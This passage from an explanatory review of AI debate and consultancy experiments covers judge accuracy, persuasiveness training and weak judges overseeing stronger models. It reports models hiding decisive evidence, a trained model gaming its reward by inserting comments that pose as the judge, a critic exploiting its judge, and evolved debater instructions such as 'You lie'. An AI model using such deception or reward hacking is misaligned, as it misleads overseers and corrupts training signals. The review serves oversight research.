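| Dishonest advocate played on a false intuition | 24% | 29% | 6 | 5 |
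| Judge stopped after one round | 8% | 25% | 2 | 4 |
| Advocate did not respond to the other side | 0% | 21% | 0 | 3 |
| Judge misread the question | 4% | 17% | 1 | 3 |
| Judge relied on superficial behavior | 8% | 13% | 2 | 2 |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% | 8% | 2 | 1 |

Judges missed clear arguments about equally often in debate and consultancy. These misses make up a much larger share of the debate errors mostly because debates produced fewer errors overall. The largest difference is in the first row, which covers obscured evidence. Only a dishonest consultant can cause this kind of error, and dishonest consultants won about 19 of their roughly 48 sessions, so obscured evidence played a part in about two thirds of their wins.

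Despite their different labels, the first two rows both include errors in which the judge decided without seeing a decisive passage. The first row includes cases where a dishonest consultant hid the passage, and the second includes cases where a dishonest debater hid it and the honest debater failed to produce it. Omission therefore remained a problem in debates, but it caused errors only when the honest debater failed in this way.

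Michael and colleagues expect more skilled advocates to make this slip less often, and more skilled consultants to hide evidence better. That is reasonable, but a more skilled dishonest debater might also make a decisive passage look unimportant. The labels also depend on hindsight, because a passage that looks like key evidence to someone who knows the answer might not have changed the judge's mind.

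### Mistakes that were not about omission

A judge's error shows naivete about omission only if the judge had reason to suspect that something was missing and gave that reason too little weight. Many of the errors in debates don't meet this condition.

A judge can miss a clear argument even when the evidence for it is on the screen. Such an oversight nearly led to the wrong verdict in the debate in which the honest advocate produced Pashkov's invoice. After the opening statements, the judge leaned toward the wrong answer because the judge thought the honest advocate's evidence did not mention arms, which seemed "a little sketchy". The judge treated silence as a bad sign but was mistaken about which advocate had been silent. The honest advocate had quoted a passage about arms, and the judge admitted the oversight in the next round.

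Judges could also be too harsh on honest mistakes. In a debate about the story "Jupiter's Joke", the honest advocate misread where some stolen emeralds had been hidden and then corrected the error. The judge counted the error as a lie and ended 90% sure of the wrong answer. Judges punished lies heavily even though Michael and colleagues had not told them to. Punishing lies this way works best when advocates rarely misread the story.

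Stopping too early is harder to classify. In a debate about "The Avenger", the question was whether Robert felt anything about killing Peter. The honest advocate quoted a line in which a tear runs down his cheek. The judge found the case thin, assumed that little more would follow, and stopped after one round with 70% confidence in the wrong answer. Another round might have let the honest advocate answer these doubts. This resembles naivete because the judge treated an incomplete record as complete, but nobody had necessarily hidden anything, and impatience would produce the same mistake.

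In a quarter of the debate errors, the judge stopped after the first round, and in another 8%, the judge stopped immediately after switching sides. Michael and colleagues propose requiring one more round in both situations.

Presentation can also change verdicts when the facts stay the same. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people each read one debate between language models about a detective story they had not read. One advocate accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote only one side's arguments and rebuttals, adding jargon, logical fallacies, length or an early point meant to anchor the reader's judgment. The changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the rewritten side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not that side was right.

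None of the four techniques had a significant effect when tested separately. Liu and colleagues used only four stories and kept only rewrites that had swayed at least one of six language models, so ordinary rhetoric may have less effect. The result is hard to attribute to naivete about omission, because both versions of each debate drew on the same evidence from the story. The longer versions are a partial exception because they added a supporting reason.

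### What judges thought was missing

The 52% of consultancy errors that involved obscured evidence are the most likely to reflect naivete. But an error gets that label because the judge did not see the evidence, whether or not the judge suspected it was there.

In the transcripts, suspicious judges gave very different probabilities. In the Pashkov consultancy, the judge complained early on about a lack of evidence for the consultant's answer but stayed at exactly 50%, as a fully naive judge would. In another consultancy, about "The Desert and the Stars", the question was whether the highest position any woman held on a certain planet was servant or farmer. The consultant argued for servant and said that the only passages on farming did not mention women. The judge wrote that "for all i know key ev could have been left out" and then gave servant 98%. That was the correct answer, but we can't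 tell from the remark how much the judge had allowed for hidden evidence. In both sessions, the judge may have lowered the probability of the consultant's answer because of the omissions, then raised it again because of the quotations that did appear.

One judge found a way to notice where a consultant had left out text. The question was why anyone in the story "Muck Man" would want to become a changeling, a person whose body doctors have altered to suit another planet. The consultant defended the wrong answer, superhuman powers, instead of the correct one, efficient labor and shorter prison sentences. Each quotation carried numbers showing its position in the story, so the judge could see the gaps between quotations and ask the consultant to fill them.

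The consultant supplied the first and last few words of one gap but left out the seven in between, which said that hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling. The judge noticed, lowered their confidence in the consultant's answer from 65% to 40%, and demanded the missing words. Once the consultant supplied them, the judge's confidence fell to 10%. The exchange took nine rounds, and Michael and colleagues describe the judge's success as atypical.

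In their feedback sessions, participants similarly advised judges to request passages from parts of the story that the consultant had not covered, and to ask for evidence against the other answer instead of evidence for it. But the judge still has to guess where to look. In the Pashkov consultancy, the judge asked for the beginning and the end of the story, and the invoice was in the middle.

### Two explanations for the same verdicts

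Acceptance rates cannot show how many judges were naive. Suppose every judge reasons correctly and accepts only consultants who offer a quotation that looks decisive. If consultants can find such a quotation for 88% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, then a is 0.88, b is 0.40 and accuracy is 74%, as in the experiment with human consultants.

Now suppose that consultants can find a decisive quotation for 84% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Half of the judges reason correctly and reject any consultant who shows no such quotation. The other half are fully naive and toss a coin in that case. Together, the judges accept a quarter of the consultants who show no decisive quotation. So a is 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.88, b is 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.40, and accuracy is again 74%.

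In the first case, teaching the judges to be skeptical would not improve accuracy, because they already do as well as they can with the quotations they get. They would need more access to the story, or an opponent who can put a misleading quotation in context. In the second case, the judges are naive, and teaching them to be skeptical would raise accuracy to 82%.

To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what judges believed about withholding. Michael and colleagues asked judges to explain their verdicts and rate the evidence, but not to estimate how likely the consultant was to have hidden something. Jin, Luca and Martin did ask for a comparable estimate in the game with five numbers, where receivers estimated how often senders disclosed each number.

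A judge in a consultancy could estimate how often honest and dishonest consultants would each find a decisive quotation for a question like this one. Bayes' rule turns those estimates into a belief about the answer when the consultant offers no such quotation. If the judge's stated probability is closer to 50% than that belief, the judge is failing to draw the inference from silence. If the stated probability matches the belief but the estimates are far from how often consultants actually find such quotations, the judge understands silence but misjudges what the story is likely to contain.

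Comparing consultancy with debate does not settle the matter either, because a second advocate can supply missing passages and also explain why a quotation is misleading. The prospect of a rebuttal may also deter the first advocate from making a false claim. Double consultancy would remove the rebuttal and its deterrent effect while still giving the judge evidence for each answer, but Michael and colleagues did not test it.

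## What happens to accuracy when advocates become more persuasive

GPT-4 was unconvincing when it argued for wrong answers in the New York University experiment, which may be why debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Later models may be more convincing, especially if developers reward them for winning verdicts. Debate is therefore useful as a training method only if the judge's accuracy does not fall as the advocates get better at winning. Two hidden-passage experiments from 2024 tested this by making advocates more persuasive in steps and measuring the judge's accuracy at each step. Khan and colleagues mostly did this by selecting the most persuasive of several drafts, while *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained the advocate models.

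### Measuring persuasiveness without an answer key

An advocate's persuasiveness is how often it wins the verdict, whether or not its answer is correct, so a developer can measure it without knowing any correct answers. The simplest measure is the win rate, the share of questions on which the judge chooses the advocate's answer. But correct answers may be easier to defend, so a debater that happened to get more of them would look more skilled than it is. Khan and colleagues therefore had each pair of debaters argue every question twice, swapping answers the second time, and averaged the results. If two debaters are equally skilled and the correct answer wins 70% of the time, a debater that starts with all the correct answers wins 70% of the first debates and 30% of the swapped ones, an average of 50%.

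To compare many debaters, they used Elo ratings, a system that chess players use. The ratings are the numbers that best fit the observed win rates under this formula:

chance that debater 1 beats debater 2 = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating 2 − rating 1) / 400))

Two debaters with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning, and a debater rated 200 points above its opponent has a 76% chance. Only the differences between ratings matter, so Khan and colleagues set the rating of one debater, a plain version of the model Claude 2.1, to zero. Debaters can be rated without every pair meeting. In this tournament, each of the 20 debaters faced only four opponents, so only 40 of the 190 possible pairs met.

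Most of the differences in strength between debaters using the same model came from best-of-N sampling. The model writes N versions of an argument, and a second model, which has not read the story, picks the one most likely to persuade the judge. A larger N makes the arguments more persuasive without training the model that writes them. Khan and colleagues also tried having the model rewrite its argument in response to criticism, but this produced less persuasive debaters than best-of-N did.

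With an answer key, a researcher can give each debater two ratings, C for debates in which it defends the correct answer and I for debates in which it defends the incorrect one. Khan and colleagues measured the judge's accuracy by having each debater argue against a copy of itself. The formula then becomes

accuracy = 1 / (1 + 10^((I − C) / 400))

Accuracy therefore depends only on the gap between the two ratings. Suppose C is 150 and I is 0, which makes the judge right 70% of the time. If both ratings rise by 100, accuracy stays at 70%. It rises to 81% if C rises by 150 and I by 50, but falls to 57% if C rises by 50 and I by 150. The debater's average rating rises by 100 in all three cases, so a developer who sees only the average cannot tell which has happened.

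### Opposite trends in debate and consultancy

For their main comparison, Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the advocate and chose the best of 16 drafts. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds.

| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No-help baseline | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story. These figures come from only 47 questions, but debate also beat consultancy and the baseline with model judges on a larger set of 400. The human baseline comes from a separate set of 24 questions, so the improvement over guessing is less certain for human judges.

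The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts in the main test. Khan and colleagues had chosen them from 30 recruits because they agreed with one another and explained their answers well, but had not checked who was most often right. The advantage of debate was clear when judges only read a finished transcript (the static format, p = 0.001) and only just significant when they could question the advocates (p = 0.048). Asking questions did not make debate more accurate. Judges in debates tended to be underconfident. When they were at least 75% sure, as they were for 65% of the verdicts in static debates, they were right 94% of the time.

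In the tournament of 20 debaters, the more persuasive ones, as measured by overall rating, also had a larger gap between C and I. The judge was more accurate when these debaters debated copies of themselves on new questions. But as consultants became more persuasive, those defending wrong answers improved most, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to argue well for correct answers, so selection had more room to improve their arguments for incorrect ones.

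Part of the decline follows from arithmetic. If a judge accepts correct consultants at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b, accuracy is (1 + a − b) / 2, and the consultant's win rate w is (a + b) / 2. Because a cannot exceed 1, b must be at least 2w − 1, so accuracy cannot exceed 1.5 − w. A consultant who wins 90% of verdicts limits the judge to 60% accuracy, and one who always wins limits the judge to 50%. Arnesen and colleagues note that the model judge in this experiment agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Debate between copies has no such limit, because each copy's average win rate is always 50%.

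An invented example shows why persuasiveness might help in debate. Suppose each draft has a 30% chance of containing a quotation that looks decisive if the advocate is honest, and a 10% chance if the advocate is dishonest. The chance that at least one of N drafts contains such a quotation is then 1 − 0.7^N for the honest advocate and 1 − 0.9^N for the dishonest one. With 16 drafts, those chances are almost 100% and 81%.

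In consultancy, a judge who reasons correctly accepts only the consultants who show such a quotation, while a fully naive judge also accepts half of the others. In debate, both judges choose the advocate who shows one if only one advocate does, and choose at random if neither does. Suppose that when both advocates show one, the judge correctly identifies the misleading quotation 80% of the time.

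| Drafts per argument | Consultancy, naive judge | Consultancy, judge who reasons correctly | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 60% | 71% | 79% |
| 16 | 55% | 59% | 83% |

Accuracy in consultancy rises at first, because a few extra drafts help honest consultants more than dishonest ones. It then falls, because honest consultants have almost nothing left to gain while dishonest ones continue to catch up. By 16 drafts, skepticism adds only about 4 points, since few consultants are silent. Accuracy in debate keeps rising only because the judge can compare two quotations that both look decisive. If the judge had to guess between them, debate would be exactly as accurate as consultancy with a careful judge.

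The tournament does not isolate persuasiveness, however. Debaters' ratings depended more on the underlying model than on how Khan and colleagues selected the arguments. GPT-4-Turbo debaters had the highest ratings, but they also invented fewer quotations and may have understood the stories better. Comparing best-of-N versions of the same model is a cleaner test because the underlying model does not change. Among the best-of-N versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, accuracy still rose with persuasiveness, though Arnesen and colleagues consider the trend ambiguous for models as strong as GPT-4.

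Results also depended on which model chose the drafts. When Khan and colleagues used a different model, GPT-4-Base, to choose them, the GPT-4-Turbo judge was less accurate, and the link between persuasiveness and accuracy was weaker. The selector's preferences differed from the judge's, and it evidently chose arguments that were less useful to the judge.

A further 519 human verdicts compared the main debater with two weaker ones. With model judges, the main debater had an average rating of 141, and the weaker two, versions of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, had ratings of 79 and −60. People were less accurate with both weaker debaters, as the model results would suggest. But they were about equally accurate with the two, although the 139-point gap between them means that the higher-rated one should win 69% of debates against the other. Khan and colleagues conclude that different things persuade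 people and models, so ratings from model judges are only a rough guide to how an advocate will affect people.

### What the judges relied on

Khan and colleagues tested model judges on transcripts with verified quotations alone, arguments alone, and both. In both debate and consultancy, judges were most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because dishonest advocates could lie more easily when they didn't have to quote. Parrish and colleagues had found a smaller difference in the same direction when human judges could skim the story. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments anyway, because transcripts without them would be less natural for people to read.

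More persuasive debaters used more and longer verified quotations. This helps explain why persuasiveness and accuracy rose together, since a debater can win by quoting the story well, and the story usually contains more support for the correct answer. Khan and colleagues expect that if quotations could not be checked, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was true. The check also has to influence the judge, and model judges sometimes believed unverified quotations despite instructions to trust only verified ones.

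Human judges' errors fit the same explanation. Judges chose wrongly in 12% of debates and 22% of consultancies. In 67% of the debate errors, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained a decisive one. In 74% of the consultancy errors, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 14% of the consultancy errors, or about 3 in every 100 consultancies, the judge went along with a dishonest consultant despite having no plausible evidence, which comes closer to naivete.

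More capable judges benefited more from debate. When Khan and colleagues gave the same debates to GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate regardless of the debaters' strength. In consultancy, a more capable judge was hardly more accurate. This may be because a consultant can omit evidence, and a judge cannot reason well about evidence it never sees.

Some model judges also showed position bias, changing their verdict when the two answers switched places. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes gave contradictory verdicts for the two orders, each with more than 98% confidence. Khan and colleagues therefore ran every debate twice, reversing the order the second time. Human judges showed little position bias when they had a transcript to read.

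Khan and colleagues asked debaters for arguments of 100, 200 or 300 words, and GPT-4-Turbo gave higher ratings to those who wrote more. An unrestricted search for persuasive arguments might therefore have produced mainly long ones. To prevent this, they rejected any debate argument outside a range of 70 to 150 words. The link they found between persuasiveness and accuracy therefore applies to debaters who could not win by writing more.

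Majority voting over several verdicts from the GPT-4-Turbo judge raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy. Voting removes errors that vary from one reading to the next, but it cannot correct a mistake that the judge makes on every reading of a one-sided transcript.

### Training debaters to win

Training can teach a model new ways to win, which best-of-N cannot do because it only selects from what the model already writes. Ansh Radhakrishnan reported in 2023 on training Claude for single-turn debates, but according to Arnesen and colleagues, that work did not significantly improve judge accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues then trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, as the advocate and used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge.

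Before any adjustment, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants were right only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore first fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier experiments to make it harder to fool. This made the judge more accurate and its confidence more realistic, so the comparison with debate was fairer to consultancy than it would have been with the original judge.

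The advocate began by imitating earlier transcripts and then debated against itself. At each of its two turns, it wrote two versions of its speech, and the debate continued separately from each, so that the judge had four finished transcripts to score. An opening speech received the average of the judge's final confidence in the two transcripts that contained it. For example, suppose one opening led to final confidences of 70% and 60% in the advocate's answer, while the alternative led to 50% and 40%. The scores are 0.65 and 0.45. Training then pushed the model toward preferring the better opening with probability

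1 / (1 + e^(−7 × (0.65 − 0.45))) = 0.80

where 7 is a constant that Arnesen and colleagues chose. The standard method, direct preference optimization, records only which speech did better and so treats narrow and decisive wins alike. The scores came entirely from the judge, so the debater never learned which answers were correct.

Training raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. On 433 test questions, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with one trained only to imitate transcripts (p < 10⁻⁶). Consultants' win rate also rose, from 36% to about 50%, but the judge became no more accurate. Training consultants therefore did no measurable harm to accuracy, whereas selecting them did in Khan and colleagues' experiment. One likely reason is that these consultants never won much more than half their verdicts,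 so the arithmetic limit on accuracy had little effect.

After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the figure varied so much that the decline was barely significant, and 98% of the quoted material in its second speech repeated its first. An unsupported claim may look weak next to an opponent's quotations but go unnoticed without them.

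Arnesen and colleagues also tested whether the new habits worked on a judge not used in training. Debaters who won more often with the trained judge also won more often with an ordinary GPT-4o (correlation 0.98). The correlation for consultants was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the judge they trained with. However, OpenAI made both judges, so the debaters may have found weaknesses that both share.

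### Both sides' evidence, or rebuttal?

In debate, unlike consultancy, the judge gets evidence for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and reads each side's reply to the other. Arnesen and colleagues separated these differences with two intermediate protocols. In ensembled consultancy, the judge reads a consultant's case for each answer separately and averages the two verdicts. In double consultancy, the judge reads both cases together, without replies.

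Averaging helps because it cancels the judge's general tendency to agree with whichever consultant it reads. Suppose A is correct, and the judge gives A 80% after reading the consultant for A but 30% after reading the consultant for B. The judge is right in the first session and wrong in the second. The average probability for A is (80% + 30%) / 2 = 55%, so the averaged verdict is correct.

The table shows accuracy over all stages of training. Questions count as easier if the debater model, before it practiced against itself, picked the correct answer when asked which side it would defend. About two thirds were easier.

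| Protocol | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Double consultancy | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| Debate | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Debate was 9 points more accurate than single consultancy, and double consultancy, which has no rebuttals, was 7 points more accurate. This suggests the judge benefited mainly from seeing the evidence for both answers. The result also fits the theory of competing senders, in which an opposed sender helps a naive receiver just by revealing what the other hides.

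Even the last 2 points may not come from rebuttal. The debaters had trained against an opponent, while double consultancy used advocates who had trained alone, so the difference may reflect better opening speeches. Judges were just as accurate after one-turn debates, in which neither debater could reply to the other, as after two-turn debates. Khan and colleagues had similarly found that model judges did best after one or two rounds.

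But the rebuttals were often poor. In a debate about why a family in one story is traveling, one advocate claimed they were missionaries and the other claimed they wanted to make money. Each began its reply by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words, which did little to help the judge decide who was right. Rebuttal might be more valuable if the advocates were better at finding mistakes than an 8-billion-parameter model.

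Rebuttal may also matter on the harder questions, where debate was 3.7 points more accurate than double consultancy, compared with 0.3 points on the easier ones. Arnesen and colleagues did not separate the effects of rebuttal and debate training within each group, so either could explain the difference. Khan and colleagues' experiment with human judges provides some direct evidence that replies matter. In 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates, the honest debater had not responded adequately to the other side.

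### Evolving strategies for persuasion

*Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) compared selecting debaters for persuasiveness with selecting them for accuracy. The researchers wrote 35 short instructions for debaters, five in each of seven styles, which included rationality, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One of the deceptive instructions was "You lie". In each of 20 generations, the debaters argued over hidden passages, the researchers discarded half of the instructions in each style, and a model wrote variations on the rest. One version of the experiment kept the instructions that won the most debates, and the other kept those that, when paired, most often led the judge to the correct answer.

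Accuracy usually fell when debaters moved from the training questions to new ones. In 83% of the combinations of model size and number of questions, the fall was smaller for instructions that Reedi and colleagues had selected for persuasion, by up to 13.94 percentage points. A strategy with a larger fall can still be more accurate on new questions, as when one drops from 80% to 68% and another scores 65% on both sets. Reedi and colleagues also report that persuasion often matched or exceeded the other method on new questions, which is a more useful result. Many of their comparisons used only 3, 5 or 10 questions for training and the same number for testing, so the selected strategies may have suited a few particular stories.

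They also report a strong correlation, 0.892, between a strategy's rating and the judge's accuracy on new questions. This figure comes from one combination, with a 7-billion-parameter model and 10 questions, and it includes a group of strategies that they deliberately kept bad. Including strategies that are terrible at both winning and informing the judge strengthens the correlation, so the figure is weaker evidence about whether the best of several competent debaters is also the most truthful.

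In the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, the rationality strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deception overtook them in the last two. This is a single run and may not be typical. Reedi and colleagues nevertheless advise against selecting for persuasion alone because doing so can encourage deception.

### Training against a critic

In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate training on mathematics problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*). They studied reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a judge model's verdicts provide the reward for training. Reward hacking occurs when the model in training learns to exploit the judge's errors instead of doing the task better. The judge could read everything the advocates wrote for it, so no evidence was hidden, but it was less capable than the model in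 training.

In the version without debate, a model wrote a solution and received a higher reward the more often the judge accepted it. This resembles consultancy, except that the model chose its own answer. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticized the solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

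Without a critic, accuracy improved early in training and then fell, while the reward kept rising. The model learned to add comments posing as the judge, and by 60% of the way through training almost every solution contained them. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. Training directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty of this comparison by treating repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They consider the sustained accuracy more important than the higher peak, since a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

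The critic found ways to exploit the judge too. In early trials without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues had to keep critiques between 50 and 150 words, which also gave the critic less room to explain subtle mistakes. They think trained debaters will exploit the judge unless developers restrict what the debaters can do.

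Instructions to be honest made little difference. One version of the instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic lost reward whenever it did. By late in training it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and it complained about ambiguous wording in the problem when it had no stronger objection. Debate training improved accuracy in this experiment, but it did not make the critic truthful.

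### When winning goes with being right

Greater persuasiveness favors the correct answer when the material that wins verdicts is easier to produce for that answer. Verified quotations often meet this condition, because a story usually contains more support for what happened than for what did not. The condition fails when the correct answer depends on the overall sense of a story. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, 26% of the wrong verdicts in debates involved a correct answer that was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In such cases, extra drafts would give the honest advocate little more to quote, while the dishonest one could still improve its argument.

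A technique that works equally well for both answers raises both a debater's correct and incorrect ratings. If both sides use it, the effects may cancel, leaving the judge no more accurate despite more persuasive debaters. If only one side uses it, the verdict can shift for reasons unrelated to the truth, as it did when Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's arguments in debates about detective stories.

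Training gives advocates a reason to exploit a judge's weaknesses. According to Kenton and colleagues, a 2026 report by Wells and colleagues found that training made proposed answers more accurate but also taught debaters to exploit a weaker judge. Accuracy can improve for a while even as the judge becomes less reliable. Kenton and colleagues also cite Gould and colleagues (2026), who found that adding a critic improved accuracy, but selecting the critic's most persuasive arguments added little. How much a critic helps may also depend on whether it recognizes wrong answers better than the judge does, as *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports.

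Developers cannot tell from win rates alone whether more persuasive advocates are making the judge less accurate. In Arnesen and colleagues' debates, verdicts improved as the win rate rose from 31% to 67%, but in the training without a critic, answers got worse as rewards rose. Developers can check by including questions with known answers and comparing how much advocates improve at arguing for right and wrong answers. If advocates for wrong answers are improving faster, more training will make the judge less accurate. The check is less reliable the more the test questions differ from the real ones, because a model may have learned to quote evidence where a quotation can settle the question and to rely on rhetoric where none can.

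## When the judge is a weaker language model

A judge in a hidden-passage experiment may go wrong because it never sees the decisive sentence, but a judge with all the evidence can also go wrong by failing to see what that evidence implies. Suppose a program crashes whenever its input is an empty list. A judge that can read the code has everything it needs to find the fault but may never think of trying an empty list. A critic that suggests this input saves the judge a search without revealing any hidden fact, and the judge still has to work out what the program would do.

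This second judge can see all the evidence but has limited ability to evaluate it. Milgrom and Roberts assume that a receiver understands any proof a sender presents, and experiments with such judges test that assumption. Naivete about withheld evidence matters less here because the judge can already see the program, though it can still misread a critic's failure to object. Developers care about this case because future AI systems may reason better than their supervisors, in addition to having read more.

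### Nine tasks in 2024

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of weakness in one experiment. They took 128 questions from each of nine tasks and gave each question two possible answers. In three tasks, the advocates could read an article that the judge could not. In the other six, the judge saw everything the advocates saw. Five of these covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge, and the sixth combined text with images.

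The advocates were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. Debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy in all three kinds of task. Consultancy is a weak baseline, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and a judge may do better by ignoring it. A judge that answers alone is a stronger baseline.

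| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone, article hidden | Debate compared with answering alone, everything visible |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

When the article was hidden, debate helped every judge except the weakest, but all of them did better when they could read the article. When nothing was hidden, only GPT-3.5 clearly benefited from debate. Gemma 7B may have been too weak to follow the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro was judging copies of itself, so the debaters were no more capable than the judge. Debate also made no significant difference on the questions with images.

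To find out why debates failed, Kenton and colleagues read 24 that had misled their strongest judge. Twelve came from a logic task in which the judge had to follow a chain of simple deductions. In 11 of these, the judge made a logical error, often even though the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in its opponent's case. The other 12 came from questions that invite popular misconceptions. Six of those questions were ambiguous, and the dishonest debater had chosen a reading that suited its answer.

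In other experiments, the advocate picked the answer it thought correct, which is closer to how a developer would use such a system. This setup is called open consultancy, or open debate if an opponent then argues for the other answer. The advocate picked correctly on 84% of the text questions where everything was visible. In open consultancy, judges believed the consultant about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, they doubted correct choices a little more than in open consultancy but caught far more of the wrong ones.

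Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the advocate picks correctly with probability c, and the judge accepts correct choices at rate a and incorrect ones at rate b, then

accuracy = c × a + (1 − c) × (1 − b)

Suppose 84% of choices are correct (c = 0.84), and consider two judges with invented acceptance rates. A judge in consultancy who accepts 95% of correct choices and 90% of incorrect ones is right 81% of the time. A judge in debate who accepts 88% of correct choices and 50% of incorrect ones is right 82% of the time. Their accuracies are nearly equal, but the first judge rejects only 10% of incorrect choices, while the second rejects half. If a developer used the first judge's verdicts as a reward, almost every choice would be rewarded, and the model would learn little about which ones were correct.

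Extra rounds, worked examples for the judge, and choosing the most persuasive of four drafts had no significant effect on accuracy. Asking judges to reason step by step before the verdict either made no difference or made them less accurate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges then trusted their own reasoning over the better reasoning in the debate. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but the effect was small and appeared mainly where the article was hidden. The models in this experiment are now old, so its mixed results are better evidence about the conditions debate needs than about what current judges can do.

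### A proposer and a critic

In May 2026, Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal examined those conditions in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. They used 976 programming contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, in which a solver infers a rule from example grids and must produce exactly the right grid. A program can check both kinds of answer, so the researchers knew which answers were correct.

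One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. Another copy, the critic, read the solution and stated whether it agreed. Neither copy had to defend an assigned answer. The weaker model then judged the solution correct or incorrect. The experiment compared this setup with open consultancy, in which the proposer argued for its solution without a critic.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judge's verdicts by macro-F1 instead of accuracy, because a judge can score well on accuracy by accepting everything from a proposer who is usually right. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect",

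F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two. An invented set of 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, shows how this works.

| Judge | Accuracy | F1 for "correct" | F1 for "incorrect" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 70% | 0.82 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Accepts 63 correct and 12 incorrect | 81% | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Accepts 63 correct and 4 incorrect | 89% | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.87 |

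The last two judges differ only in false acceptances. Eight fewer per hundred solutions raise macro-F1 by 11 points.

Debate clearly improved macro-F1 in three of the five pairs of models. The table shows how often each model solved the problems alone and how much higher macro-F1 was in debate than in consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts for which the judge had worked through the problem on its own.

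| Task | Stronger model and judge | Solved alone | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
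| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's rate of false acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, while false rejections stayed about the same. These figures are probably shares of all verdicts, since a fall of that size among wrong solutions alone would be too small to produce the gains. F1 rose by 21 to 25 points for "incorrect" verdicts and by 4 to 7 for "correct" ones. Some of that difference is arithmetic, because incorrect solutions were the smaller group, as in the invented example.

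False acceptances do more harm in training than false rejections, because they reward a model for bad answers, while false rejections only withhold reward from good ones. A critic can change a judge's verdicts without exposing errors. When Opus 4.5 was the judge and saw only the solution and the critic's first message, its acceptance rate was 33 percentage points higher for correct solutions than it had been without a critic, and 8.5 points higher for incorrect ones. Without a critic, it had been rejecting solutions that were too hard for it to find itself, and the critic mostly made it more likely to accept them.

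### Claims to check or testimony to summarize

Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees the solution alone. The judge must also check the critic's claims rather than treat them as testimony. For example, if the critic says that a program fails on an empty list, a judge who checks the claim might trace the program on an empty list. A judge who treats it as testimony might write that the critic reports a failure while the proposer denies it, and then decide which of them sounds more credible.

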